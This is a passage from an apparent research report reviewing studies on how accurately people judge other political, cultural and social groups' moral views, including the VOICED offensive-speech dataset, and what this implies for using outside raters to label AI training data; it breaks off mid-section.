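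Graham and colleagues didn't check whether people's own views were closer to their opponents' answers than the guesses were, but their averages allow a rough comparison. On the relevance of Harm, liberals' own average of 4.00 is 0.57 points from conservatives' actual average, while the whole sample's average guess about conservatives, 2.46, is 0.97 points away. Liberals' own answers therefore represented conservatives better on this measure, on average, than guesses about how a conservative would answer. Across the five concerns and both parts of the questionnaire, liberals' own views are closer than the guesses on five of ten measures. Liberals' guesses alone would probably compare even less well, because they were further off about conservatives than other people's guesses.

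Guesses about liberals were much better. On all ten measures, the guesses were closer to liberals' actual answers than conservatives' own answers were, although more than half of the people guessing were liberals.

### Who is wrong about whom

Before the study, there were reasons to expect any of the three political groups to be the most accurate. Research on polarization suggested that moderates would be, because strong partisans on both sides distort the other side's views. Graham and colleagues cite an earlier study by Judd and Park in which people who identified most strongly with their own party exaggerated the other party's positions most. Research linking conservatism to closed-mindedness suggested that liberals would be the most accurate, while moral foundations theory suggested that conservatives would be. According to this theory, liberals feel the moral pull of loyalty, authority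 and purity less strongly than conservatives do, so when conservatives support a policy that seems to hurt people, liberals may conclude that conservatives don't care about harm.

The results below are average errors, measured roughly in standard deviations. A minus sign means that people guessed too low.

| People guessing | Conservatives' Harm and Fairness | Conservatives' Ingroup, Authority and Purity | Liberals' Harm and Fairness | Liberals' Ingroup, Authority and Purity |
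|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −0.98 | +0.55 | +0.40 | −0.62 |
| Moderates | −0.48 | +0.28 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Conservatives | −0.34 | +0.34 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

Liberals had the largest average error on all five moral concerns. Their worst mistake by far was underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives were the most accurate about those two concerns, and moderates were the most accurate about the other three.

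People also had an exaggerated view of their own side's values. Liberals thought the typical liberal cared even less about loyalty, authority and purity than liberals really do, and conservatives underestimated other conservatives' concern about harm and fairness.

Conservatives did not consistently judge the moral gap between the two sides more accurately than liberals did. In the relevance part, they guessed a gap of 0.58 points on Harm, almost exactly the real 0.57, but only because they underestimated both sides by similar amounts. In the same part, they exaggerated the gaps on Authority and Purity slightly more than liberals did. The real gap on Authority was 0.43 points, but conservatives guessed 1.11 and liberals 1.09. For Purity, it was 0.69, and they guessed 1.53 and 1.39 respectively.

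The sample is another reason for caution. The median participant was 28, and everyone had chosen to visit a psychology website. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that conservatives who do this may live among liberals and know them unusually well. A sample of rural conservatives might make larger errors. The sample also had too many people who called themselves only slightly conservative, which could make the real gap look smaller than it is nationally. Graham and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people and found that the guesses still exaggerated the gap. The survey supplied only real answers, so the guesses still came entirely from website visitors.

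Later evidence on the asymmetry is limited but points the same way. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) asked 240 Democrats and 106 Republicans whether the average member of the other party would find it acceptable to cheat on a spouse. 38% of Democrats said the average Republican would, but 11% of Republicans accepted it. 27% of Republicans said the average Democrat would, but 9% of Democrats accepted it. Members of both parties misjudged the other side, Democrats somewhat more often. This was one question put to a small online sample, so it can't settle the matter, but it gives little reason to think that liberals judge the other side more accurately.

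### What people think "typical" means

Some of the exaggeration may come from the word "typical". A participant asked about a typical conservative might picture someone who holds every conservative view strongly. Her answer could then be accurate about that imagined person but wrong about the average conservative.

Participants may have taken "typical" to mean "strongly partisan", so Graham and colleagues also compared the guesses with the answers of people who had placed themselves at the extreme ends of the political scale. This explains the exaggeration fairly well for some concerns. In the agreement part of the questionnaire, participants guessed that liberals and conservatives differed by 2.04 points on Authority. The real gap was 1.20 points between all liberals and all conservatives but 1.89 between the extremes, so most of the exaggeration disappears when the guesses are compared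 with the extremes. Purity shows a similar pattern.

The guess about conservatives' concern for harm was too low, whichever group of conservatives in the sample "typical" refers to. Even the most conservative participants rated the relevance of Harm at 3.23 on average, well above the guess of 2.46.

A rater faces the same ambiguity if a developer asks which answer "a conservative" would prefer. Asking "What percentage of conservatives would prefer answer A?" avoids it and lets the rater report that a group is divided. Graham and colleagues asked for a single typical answer, so their results don't show whether people know how much members of each side disagree with one another.

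### Do people think their opponents accept blatant wrongs?

Puryear and colleagues had about 700 Americans estimate what percentage of each party approved of acts that almost everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, wrongful imprisonment and child pornography. The sample was matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. On average, participants thought that 22.8% of their political opponents approved. The actual figure was less than 5% for both parties, according to a Scientific American article about the research.

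Participants also overestimated approval within their own party, putting it at 13.2%. Puryear and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate small percentages of any kind. If the true figure is just under 5%, participants' estimates were about 18 points too high for their opponents and 8 points too high for their own party. Roughly half of the error about opponents therefore seems to come from a general difficulty with small percentages, with the rest specific to the other party.

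The size of the error also varies between samples. In a later experiment by the same team, a comparison group of online participants who expected to chat with an opponent estimated approval among their opponents at 15.4%.

An estimate of 23% would usually be good enough for a rater, because she would still predict the right majority. However, Puryear and colleagues also ran a survey closer to what raters do, and there the errors did change verdicts. The 346 Democrats and Republicans who answered the question about cheating judged seven such acts "acceptable" or "immoral", first giving their own view and then predicting the other party's. On average, they expected opponents to call 5.28 of the seven immoral, but they themselves called 6.60 immoral, regardless of party.

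If most members of each party condemned all seven acts, as the figures strongly suggest, participants predicted the other party's majority view correctly about 75% of the time. Their own opinions, the own-view baseline, would have matched it about 94% of the time, so trying to predict the other side's view made them less accurate. The baseline is high here because the acts were chosen as extreme cases that nearly everybody agrees about. On questions that divide the parties, it would be lower, and predictions about opponents could be much more useful.

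### Belief or dislike?

Someone who says in a survey that a quarter of Republicans approve of wrongful imprisonment may be expressing her opinion of Republicans rather than reporting what she believes. Researchers call this expressive responding. If it were common, studies of this kind would exaggerate how wrong people are about their opponents.

The usual test is to pay people for correct answers, which gives anyone who knows the truth a reason to report it. Puryear and colleagues offered half of the 700 participants a $0.50 bonus for estimates within 5% of the true figures. Estimates of opponents' approval were about 3 points lower with the bonus, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The bonus was small, but Puryear and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger payments made little further difference. They also found that active partisans on Twitter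 had become more likely since 2013 to use words such as "rapist" and "sociopath" when discussing politics, but they acknowledge that such posts can't show what people privately believe.

A shared stereotype explains Graham and colleagues' results better than dislike does. Moderates, who have less reason to insult either side, also exaggerated the differences. Liberals underestimated their own side's loyalty and respect for authority, which dislike of conservatives doesn't readily explain. Dislike may still add to some of the errors, such as liberals' very low guesses about conservatives' compassion.

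Researchers disagree about how far people think of their political opponents as immoral. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* argues that partisans look down on the other side's intelligence more than its morals. It also describes research in which people rated the two sides further apart on morality than on sociability or ability to get things done, though all three ratings seemed to reflect the same general dislike. Some answers about an opponent's moral values may therefore partly reflect how much the respondent likes that opponent.

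People may also express dislike of political opponents more freely than dislike of other groups. Many people try not to appear prejudiced about race or gender, which could lead them to underestimate differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which white students estimated the characteristics of Black students and were generally accurate, but underestimated some of the differences. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that raters who estimate the moral gap between liberals and conservatives at twice its actual size will do the same for every pair of groups.

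### Predicting one person at a time

In the studies described so far, participants described a whole political group. A research team at King's College London and Oxford instead asked 256 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to predict the opinions of individuals (King's College London, *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views*, 2024). Each participant rated a statement, such as one about whether immigrants benefit society, and then saw how another person had answered it. If the two disagreed, the researchers counted that person as part of the participant's out-group. The participant then predicted the person's answer to a different statement, for example about legal abortion, and said how confident they were in the prediction.

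*People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs of those…* (Payne and Catmur, 2024) summarizes a study in which participants were wrong about out-group members more than 60% of the time, although their average confidence was 75%. More confident participants were more accurate about in-group members but more likely to be wrong about out-group members. Participants could ask to see up to five more answers from the person whose beliefs they were predicting, but according to King's College London, their predictions about out-group members were still consistently wrong afterwards.

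A later study by the same team found that participants were usually wrong even about people who agreed with them. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) repeated the basic task with 142 Americans and 56 pairs of statements. Participants predicted 38.3% of answers correctly for people who disagreed with them (the out-group), so they were again wrong more than 60% of the time. They predicted 44.5% correctly for the in-group, a difference of about 6 percentage points.

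Payne and colleagues also scored predictions strictly, counting one as correct only if it matched the person's exact answer on a five-point scale. A prediction of "slightly agree" was wrong if the answer was "strongly agree". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Knowing a person's answer to one statement in a pair gave fairly little information about her answer to the other, because the average correlation between them was only 0.34, so even an excellent judge would often be wrong. A rater who only has to choose which of two answers a person would prefer might do considerably better.

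The two studies differ on how confidence relates to accuracy. In the later one, participants who were more confident about an out-group member were slightly more likely to be right, though the link was only about half as strong as for in-group members. Confidence is therefore probably a weak guide to accuracy rather than a misleading one. A developer who kept only the vicarious ratings that raters felt sure about would gain some accuracy at best, and less for groups the raters disagree with.

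The later study is also limited as evidence about minorities, because the people whose answers participants had to predict had all given the most common answers in an earlier survey of 703 Americans. Anyone who disagreed with them on the first statement therefore held the less common view. The study shows how well people predict widespread opinions they don't share, not how well they predict the opinions of a small community. In a further experiment, telling participants which predictions were wrong improved their later predictions about the same people.

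### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

Questionnaires about moral concerns may exaggerate how much political groups differ when they judge particular cases. Researchers can check this with moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Studies using such dilemmas found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to sacrifice one person to save several.

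*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains why the footbridge case can't show that conservatives care more about moral rules. A person may refuse to push the man because they care strongly about the rule against killing, because they care little about the number of deaths, or because they prefer not to act.

Some research separates these motives by giving people four versions of each moral dilemma. In one set, a hospital director must decide how to handle a foreign student with a contagious virus. In some versions, acting would break a moral rule, because the only medicine that stops the virus from spreading would kill the student. In others, a moral rule calls for action, because the student will die unless she goes home for treatment. The researchers also vary whether acting does more good than harm overall. Someone who follows moral rules will act only in the versions where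 a rule calls for it, while someone who dislikes acting will refuse in all four. The pattern of a person's answers shows how much each motive matters to them.

Gawronski and Ng report three studies of political differences in responses to moral dilemmas, with participants from the United States and Britain. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.13. The two sides did not differ in how sensitive they were to moral rules or in how much they preferred not to act. The studies therefore do not support an outsider's expectation that conservatives would follow moral rules more strictly in these dilemmas.

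Correlations this small barely help predict a verdict. If the two political sides were equally large, both answers to a dilemma were equally popular, and politics had a correlation of 0.12 with the answer people chose, someone guessing from politics alone would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other characteristics mattered more. When Gawronski and Ng combined the available studies, women were more sensitive to moral rules than men, with a correlation of about 0.50, although that estimate is imprecise. The dilemmas mostly concern harm and care, so political differences over loyalty, authority or purity could still be larger.

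### What each position can claim

Ordinary people, with no training and no time to look anything up, knew which side cared more about each of the five concerns, which supports the use of outside raters. Raters chosen for their knowledge of a group might make smaller errors. But exaggerating the differences between groups can still mislead a rater who gets their direction right. Suppose a rater has to choose between the two dementia answers on behalf of conservatives. Answer A appeals to duty towards parents, which is close to Authority, and answer B to the exhausted mother's health, which is a matter of Harm. If the rater shares the stereotype that conservatives rank Harm near the bottom, she will confidently choose A. But conservatives rated Harm as more relevant than Authority in one part of the questionnaire, though they scored higher on Authority in the other, so they might well be divided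 over this case or prefer B.

This evidence mainly supports asking a group's own members, since first-person ratings would have avoided the largest errors. That holds only when members report their own views. Conservatives also underestimated their own side's compassion, so asking them what a typical conservative thinks would have reproduced some of the stereotype.

The extent of disagreement among people on the same political side is useful to those who favour statistical prediction. If people's politics reveal so little about how they will judge a dilemma, a system that learns from individuals' earlier ratings has more information than an outsider who knows only their party. However, none of these studies tested such a system, and a model trained on text in which liberals and conservatives describe each other could learn the same exaggerations.

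## How accurately people judge other cultures and those they speak for

People also misjudge groups outside American politics, and so do some people whose job is to judge for others, though their errors don't always take the same form. So even if Americans' errors about their political opponents come from the hostility of party politics, a developer still has reason to worry about asking a British rater to judge for Brazilians, or a Christian to judge for atheists.

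### 434 perceptions on one scale

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) combines 81 papers, mostly from economics, in which people estimated something about others, such as how many immigrants live in their country or how many fellow citizens evade taxes. The papers cover 434 such perceptions and more than a million observations, and 53 of the papers supplied enough data for the main analysis.

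The studies used different units, so Bursztyn and Yang counted an estimate in any of them as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. The standard deviation measures how widely people vary around their average, so this definition is more lenient on questions where people differ a lot. If a group's scores on a moral question have a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate can be half a point off and still count as correct. Incomes vary so much that nearly every estimate counted as correct on a few income questions.

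Even so, most respondents were correct on only 20% of the perceptions, and over three quarters were wrong on more than 30%. Errors were no smaller in studies that paid people for accuracy, or in those that asked for percentages instead of absolute numbers. People also weren't clearly more accurate when the true value was near the middle of the scale, so their known trouble with very small percentages probably doesn't explain most of these errors.

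Bursztyn and Yang warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception. A developer therefore can't use the figures to estimate how often raters would be wrong about a randomly chosen question.

They also point out that nearly all such studies treat what people say about themselves as the truth. People may hide a view that carries a stigma, and their estimates of what others think may be more honest than their answers about themselves. An outsider's vicarious rating could then be closer to a group's real opinion than its members' own ratings. Several studies checked for this and found that it mattered little, but one on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic found that it did.

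### Closer to one's own group, further from the other

To compare errors about in-groups and out-groups fairly, Bursztyn and Yang used only the eight papers that asked the same question about both. Five of these are about Democrats and Republicans, and one of those five is Graham and colleagues' study of moral stereotypes. The comparison therefore adds less to the evidence on American partisans than the size of the whole review suggests.

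On more than half of the questions, people were more often right about their own group than about the other one. For example, Democrats were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Estimates of out-groups also varied more from person to person. Bursztyn and Yang call errors about out-groups "much larger", but they compare how many people were right and don't give a single figure for how much larger the average error was.

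Seventeen papers in the review, including several of those eight, recorded both what people thought of others and the same people's own attitudes or behaviour. The two were usually correlated. Swiss students who donated to a charitable fund, for instance, gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students donated, with a correlation of 0.38. False consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view, would produce this pattern. But people may also adopt the views they believe to be common around them, and Bursztyn and Yang don't claim to know whether people's own views or their beliefs about others came first.

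When people estimated the views of an out-group, the correlation turned negative, meaning that they tended to think the out-group's views were the opposite of their own. This may be partly accurate, since most of the out-groups were opposing parties, which do disagree about many things. But the same assumption can mislead a rater. If she thinks it wrong to lie to a father with dementia about where he is being taken, she may assume that a group she feels distant from would disagree. She would probably be wrong, because most groups dislike such lies too, and her own opinion would have been the better label. This may be one reason why Americans predicting their opponents' verdicts on blatant wrongs did worse than the own-view baseline.

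Psychologists explain such errors in several ways. People may stereotype, overstating whatever is distinctive about a group. They may also project, assuming that others are like themselves, which fits the estimates of in-groups but not the reversal for out-groups. Motivated reasoning could explain both, if people like to believe that their own side agrees with them and the other side doesn't. Bursztyn and Yang conclude that most existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

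They also measured whether people err equally in both directions, by dividing the number who erred in the more common direction by the number who erred in the other. A ratio of 1 means that as many people guess too high as too low. Only about 10% of results were close to 1. In almost half, the ratio was above 2.5, which means that at least 71% of those who guessed wrong erred in the same direction. In Europe, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it, and in the United States the ratio is above 11. A developer therefore can't assume that one rater's mistake will cancel out another's.

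### What "they" think of what "we" do

In another line of research, people predict how the other side will react to something their own side has done. *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants. In a typical scenario, one American political party tries to pass a rule that would hurt the other, for example by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it to theirs and reported how much they disliked it.

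People consistently expected more dislike than there was. Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong. The error was nearly as large when the scenario mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so it didn't depend on what participants thought of Republicans or Democrats.

One of the experiments, with a nationally representative sample of 536 people, comes close to comparing vicarious ratings by members and outsiders. Both opponents and members of the affected party estimated how a member of that party, other than themselves, would react. Both groups guessed too high, but members did so by less. If the real average dislike had been 50 on the scale, Lees and Cikara's regression coefficients would put the members' guess at about 58 and the opponents' at about 68. Outsiders were therefore roughly twice as far off as members, and members shared nearly half of the outsiders' error. Puryear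 and colleagues' survey on blatant wrongs showed a similar pattern.

The results were less uniform for men and women. An experiment with 286 people used conflicts such as opening a single-gender school choir to the other gender. Women overestimated how much men would object, while men's estimates of women's reactions were not significantly wrong. Both sexes had made similar guesses, but women objected more strongly than men, so those guesses were about right for women and too high for men. The men's accuracy was therefore a coincidence, which would not have been apparent if only men had been asked.

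Lees and Cikara also reversed the party scenarios so that the party acting gave something up, such as its control of the board that draws election districts. Among 499 participants, the study detected no error in estimates of how much the other side would support this. Participants also recognized that Democrats were slightly more supportive than Republicans. Thus the same kind of people, recruited the same way, could judge the other party's reaction fairly well on average when the question did not set the two groups against each other. This is encouraging for raters because most requests to a chatbot don't involve one group gaining at another's expense.

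Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues, in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 participants in 26 countries. They replaced Democrats and Republicans with groups divided by a local conflict, and found that people in many settings overestimated the other side's hostility. This is good evidence that the error isn't limited to the United States. However, Lees and Cikara co-authored the study. The sample also averaged fewer than 400 people per country, which is enough to establish a general pattern but makes comparisons between countries less precise.

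Knowing what another group thinks of one's own group is different from knowing its values. A person could understand exactly how much a religious community cares about tradition and still overestimate how much its members resent her, or predict their resentment correctly without knowing how they would rank a father's wishes against a mother's health. In one respect, these experiments resemble rating work more closely than a values questionnaire does, because participants had to predict a verdict on a particular action. But the action always came from one group and affected the other, which rarely happens when a rater compares two answers about a care home.

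### Nations, religions and ethnic minorities

Few studies ask people directly about the moral values of another religion or nation and then check the answers. *How Do U.S. Christians and Atheists Stereotype One Another's Moral Values?* describes one that used the same moral foundations theory as Graham and colleagues. Christians and atheists in the United States rated moral values as themselves, as a typical Christian and as a typical atheist. Atheists believed that atheists cared more about fairness and justice than Christians did, while Christians believed that Christians cared more about every moral value, including fairness and justice. At least one group must have had the direction of the difference wrong or imagined a difference that didn't exist. That is a worse error than the exaggeration that Graham and colleagues found, since people in their study knew which political side cared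 more about each concern.

People in a violent conflict can also fail to see that the other side shares one of their values. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* summarises research on Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which found that the vast majority of both groups opposed violence, but each thought the other was significantly less opposed to it. Here, as with American partisans, a rater who gave her own view on whether violence is acceptable would have matched the other group's majority.

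Beliefs about whole nations are often inaccurate too, though the best-known research is about personality, not values. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reviews studies comparing national stereotypes with measured traits. Canadians describe the typical Canadian as almost the opposite of how Americans describe the typical American, but when people in both countries rated a fellow citizen they knew well, the average profiles did not differ. Northern Italians, southern Italians and foreigners all believe that southern Italians are warmer and more easy-going than northerners, yet personality ratings of actual people show no such difference. Agreement on a stereotype, even among the people it describes, therefore does not prove that it is true.

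The Canadian result also suggests asking raters what the Canadians they know would prefer, instead of what a typical Canadian would prefer. This might lead them to draw on experience rather than the stereotype. It would only help raters who know enough members of the group, and the people they know may not be typical of it.

People can also misjudge the values of others in their own country. In *The perception of family city and country values is often biased*, Hanel (2018) reports four studies with 1,763 participants from Brazil, Germany and the UK. Participants underestimated how much their compatriots cared about the more important values and overestimated how much they cared about the less important ones. They therefore saw smaller differences in importance between values than there were.

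The most useful evidence on ethnic minorities comes from research on the environment. Behavioral Scientist's *Who Cares About the Environment?* describes a 2016 survey in which Adam Pearson and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,212 American adults to rate their own concern about the environment and that of various demographic groups. Members of ethnic minorities reported more concern than white people did, even after the researchers accounted for politics, gender, education and income. But Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2022) write that Americans widely misperceive minorities and people on low incomes as less concerned about issues such as climate change than white and richer people.

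Getting the direction of a difference between groups wrong matters more for training a model than exaggerating its size, which usually leaves a rater's choice between two answers unchanged. A rater who has the direction backwards may confidently pick the wrong answer, so a developer who recruited her to make the model serve minorities better would end up harming them. Suppose two answers about a planned motorway differ in how much weight they give to air pollution. If a rater wrongly believes that Black residents care less about pollution than white residents do, her vicarious ratings will push the model away from the answer that more Black residents might want.

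What people get wrong about a group depends on the topic. When Schuldt and colleagues asked about COVID-19, another threat that hit minorities and poorer Americans harder, they found a different pattern of misperceptions. A developer therefore can't learn the direction of the error on one topic and reverse it on all the others. Raters' accuracy on environmental questions is weak evidence of their accuracy on health, and even weaker evidence of their accuracy on family duty or blasphemy.

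Beyond this, there is little evidence on minorities. Bursztyn and Yang's main analysis includes several papers on immigrants, but they deal with matters such as how many immigrants there are and how educated they are. Only one of the papers, on the patriotism of American Muslims, is mainly about what a religious or ethnic minority itself thinks. This is because checking an outsider's guess about, say, Hindus in Canada requires a good survey of Hindus in Canada, and general population surveys include too few of them. As a result, researchers often haven't measured how accurate outsiders are about the groups for which a developer would most like to use outside raters.

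### Relatives, politicians and development staff

Relatives who decide for unconscious patients have often known them for decades, an advantage that no rater has. Yet a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and others deciding on patients' behalf predicted their treatment choices correctly only about two times in three. How good this is depends on what share of patients want the treatment. If half wanted it, random guesses would be right 50% of the time, and a score of two in three would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. If two thirds wanted it, someone who had never met the patient could do equally well by always guessing yes.

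This doesn't show that relatives are worse judges than raters, because predicting one person's choice is harder than predicting what most members of a group would choose. But it does weaken the argument that outside raters must be acceptable because society trusts relatives with much graver decisions. Families may have a right to decide, or patients may want them to, even if families often predict wrongly. Neither justification applies to a rater the group has never heard of.

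David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked candidates for American state legislatures to estimate public opinion on political issues. Candidates from both parties tended to overestimate how conservative voters were, even though politicians ought to be better informed than most people about groups they don't belong to. Like Mansbridge's right-handed legislator with left-handed voters, they have a reason to learn what those groups want, because those groups can vote them out.

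Bursztyn and Yang's comparison includes seven of the candidates' estimates, and all seven rank in roughly the least accurate fifth. Of its ten estimates of constituents' opinions by senior legislative staff, four are among the most lopsided tenth of all results, meaning that nearly everyone who was wrong was wrong in the same direction. These rankings show that an electoral incentive is not enough to make estimates accurate or to spread the errors evenly. They don't prove that politicians and their staff know less about the public than ordinary people would, because they compare people who answered different questions.

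Politicians may misjudge their constituents' views partly because the people who write letters, attend meetings or give money aren't a random sample of the district. A legislator who listens carefully to these people could understand their views well and still be wrong about the district as a whole. Raters who learn about a group from its most vocal members online would have the same problem.

The World Bank ran a similar test on its own staff for its *World Development Report 2015*. It asked them to predict the beliefs and attitudes of poor people in developing countries, then compared the predictions with the answers of representative samples. *Development Experts and Their Biases* (2014) quotes the report's finding that 42% of staff predicted most poor people in Nairobi would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilization. Only 11% of the poor people sampled there agreed.

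The 42% is the share of staff who predicted wrongly, not their average estimate, so most staff did not make this mistake. But the question was easy by a rater's standards, since staff only had to know which side an overwhelming majority was on. More than 80% of Kenyan children were getting their immunizations, which development professionals could have known or looked up. Staff would presumably have been more accurate if they had answered with their own opinions, because few highly educated development staff are likely to believe that vaccines sterilize people.

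Staff in the Bank's country offices predicted no better than staff at headquarters, and those who worked directly on poverty did no better than those who worked on other issues. The Bank took this as a sign of a "shared mental model" that direct exposure to poverty had not corrected. If that is right, experts who have worked with a group can still see it the same way their colleagues do, and a developer who hires several such experts may get the same mistake from each of them.

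## What happens when raters label on behalf of another group

Most participants in the studies so far described a group in general or predicted its reaction to a short scenario. A paid rater instead judges one real text after another, often quickly. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked people doing this kind of work whether comments on American news videos offended them, and whether the same comments would offend people with other political affiliations. Their dataset, VOICED, contains first-person and vicarious ratings of the same comments, so raters' guesses can be compared directly with the own-view baseline.

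### How VOICED worked

The 2,310 comments come from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC and date from 2014 to 2022. Weerasooriya and colleagues used nine automatic detectors of offensive language to choose a mix of easy and hard cases. Nearly all the detectors flagged some of the comments, almost none flagged others, and about half flagged the rest. The set has 1,110 comments about politics in general, 600 that contain the word "abortion" and 600 that contain "gun".

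The raters were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In a pilot study, 66% were Democrats and only 11% were Independents. For the final study, Weerasooriya and colleagues therefore reserved at least six of the 20 places per comment for Democrats, six for Republicans and six for Independents. Raters earned $3 for a batch of 30 comments, which took about 23 minutes, or about 46 seconds to read each comment and answer all the questions about it.

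One of those questions was how offensive the rater found the comment, and others asked how offensive members of the other two groups would find it. Weerasooriya and colleagues reduced the answers to "offensive" or "not offensive" and took each group's majority vote. One comment, for example, said that Donald Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and predicted that Independents would too, but Independents did not.

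### Guesses did no better than raters' own opinions

The table shows Cohen's kappa for the 1,110 general comments. The third column compares a group's guesses with the other group's actual answers. The fourth, the own-view baseline, compares the two groups' first-person answers.

| Raters | Target group | Kappa of their guesses | Kappa of their own views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | +0.04 |
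| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.02 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues report the kappas but not the differences between them. Over the six pairings, the kappas for the guesses are on average about 0.01 higher than those for the raters' own views. If every group called half the comments offensive, that would mean one extra correct label in 200 comments. The paper gives no confidence intervals. On the same assumption, a kappa of this size from 1,110 comments has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so even the largest differences in the table could be due to chance.

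The baseline also changes how to read the ranking of the groups. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans struggle most to understand others, because they predicted Democrats' answers less well than Independents did, and Independents' answers less well than Democrats did. But Republicans' lower scores seem to come from holding different opinions, not from having less insight. Their own views were further from those of both groups, and their guesses about Democrats scored 0.04 better than their own views did, the largest gain in the table.

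If this result held generally, a developer would gain almost nothing by asking raters to imagine another group's reaction. Raters may still change many of their labels when asked, but introduce about as many errors as they correct. The developer could save time by collecting only raters' own views, and would do better to choose raters whose views resemble the target group's. To approximate Democrats' labels, for example, it could use Independents' own views (0.43) instead of Republicans' (0.34). This gain of 0.09 is more than twice the largest gain from asking anyone to guess.

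It would also undermine much of the case for informed outside raters. Outsiders could then represent a group only if they already agreed with it, as Mansbridge's Illinois legislator agreed with his voters. However, the raters in VOICED were ordinary online workers who weren't chosen for their knowledge of the other side. Asking raters to label on a group's behalf, instead of giving their own views, might improve accuracy more if they know the group well.

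### Abortion and guns

On comments about abortion, raters would have done better to give their own opinions than to guess another group's. All six sets of guesses scored below the baseline of raters' own opinions, by an average of 0.11.

The largest drops were between Republicans and Independents. Their own reactions to these comments matched fairly well, with a kappa of 0.36, but kappa was only 0.15 for Independents' guesses about Republicans and 0.18 for Republicans' guesses about Independents. With 600 comments, the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.04 if half the comments are offensive, so drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Each group seems to have overestimated how much the other differed from it, which fits the tendency to exaggerate moral differences that Graham and colleagues found.

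The guesses about Democrats show that raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, the highest agreement between any two sets of human answers that Weerasooriya and colleagues compared in this way. Yet their guesses matched Democrats' actual answers no better than chance (kappa was −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents). The two groups also agreed more about Democrats' reactions than about their own, so they apparently shared a clear but mistaken picture of Democrats.

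The general comments showed a milder version of this. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other at 0.49 about what would offend Republicans, but their guesses matched Republicans' answers at only 0.37 and 0.35.

This is a problem for developers because they often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality. For instance, OpenAI selected InstructGPT's labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. A team of Republicans and Independents labelling abortion comments on Democrats' behalf would easily pass such a check, and the developer would discover the error only by asking Democrats.

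### How far these results can be trusted

Some of the low kappas may be poor measures of raters' insight. Democrats hardly agreed with the other two groups about abortion comments even when everyone gave their own view (0.05 with Republicans and 0.03 with Independents). On gun comments, kappas between the three groups' own views ranged from −0.04 to −0.01, and kappas for guesses ranged from −0.04 to 0.04. Democrats and Independents agreed moderately about politics in general, so it would be surprising if their reactions to gun comments really had nothing in common.

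One possible explanation is that most of these comments received the same label. If two groups each call 90 out of 100 comments offensive, they will agree on 82 on average by chance alone, so agreement on 82 comments gives a kappa of 0. In that case, a low kappa means neither group's answers help predict which few comments the other will accept.

Small panels are another source of error, because each party's label for a comment was usually the majority vote of six or seven people. If 60% of Democrats would find a comment offensive, a panel of seven randomly chosen Democrats would still call it inoffensive 29% of the time, which no outsider could predict. But this noise should affect guesses and the own-view baseline about equally, so it doesn't explain why Republicans and Independents did so much worse when they guessed each other's reactions to abortion comments. To find out how much better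 any outsider could have done, a researcher would have to compare two separate panels from the same party.

Offence is also only one part of morality, and people can often predict it without knowing a group's values. Republicans called 94% of the general comments containing one particular swear word offensive, and Democrats called 88% offensive, so a rater from either party who reported her own reaction would usually have matched the other party's. Other comments require more insight, such as one that played down the number of COVID-19 deaths without swearing, which offended Democrats but not Republicans.

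People may also find a comment offensive and still think others should be free to post it. Of the general comments that each group found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23%, and Independents 17%. Deciding whether to remove a comment means weighing the offence against freedom of speech, so that judgment is closer to what this report calls a moral priority than a judgment of offence alone. But Weerasooriya and colleagues report only raters' own views on removal. Neither answer about the father with dementia would offend many people, and VOICED provides no direct evidence on whether raters could predict which answer another group would prefer.

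### A second analysis of the same ratings

Pandita and colleagues reanalysed VOICED without reducing each group to its majority vote. Their main measure for comparing groups, cross-replication reliability, works like kappa but compares individual raters in one group with those in another. The scores are lower than the kappas above because individuals' answers vary more than majority votes do.

Even so, the comparison with raters' own views comes out much the same:

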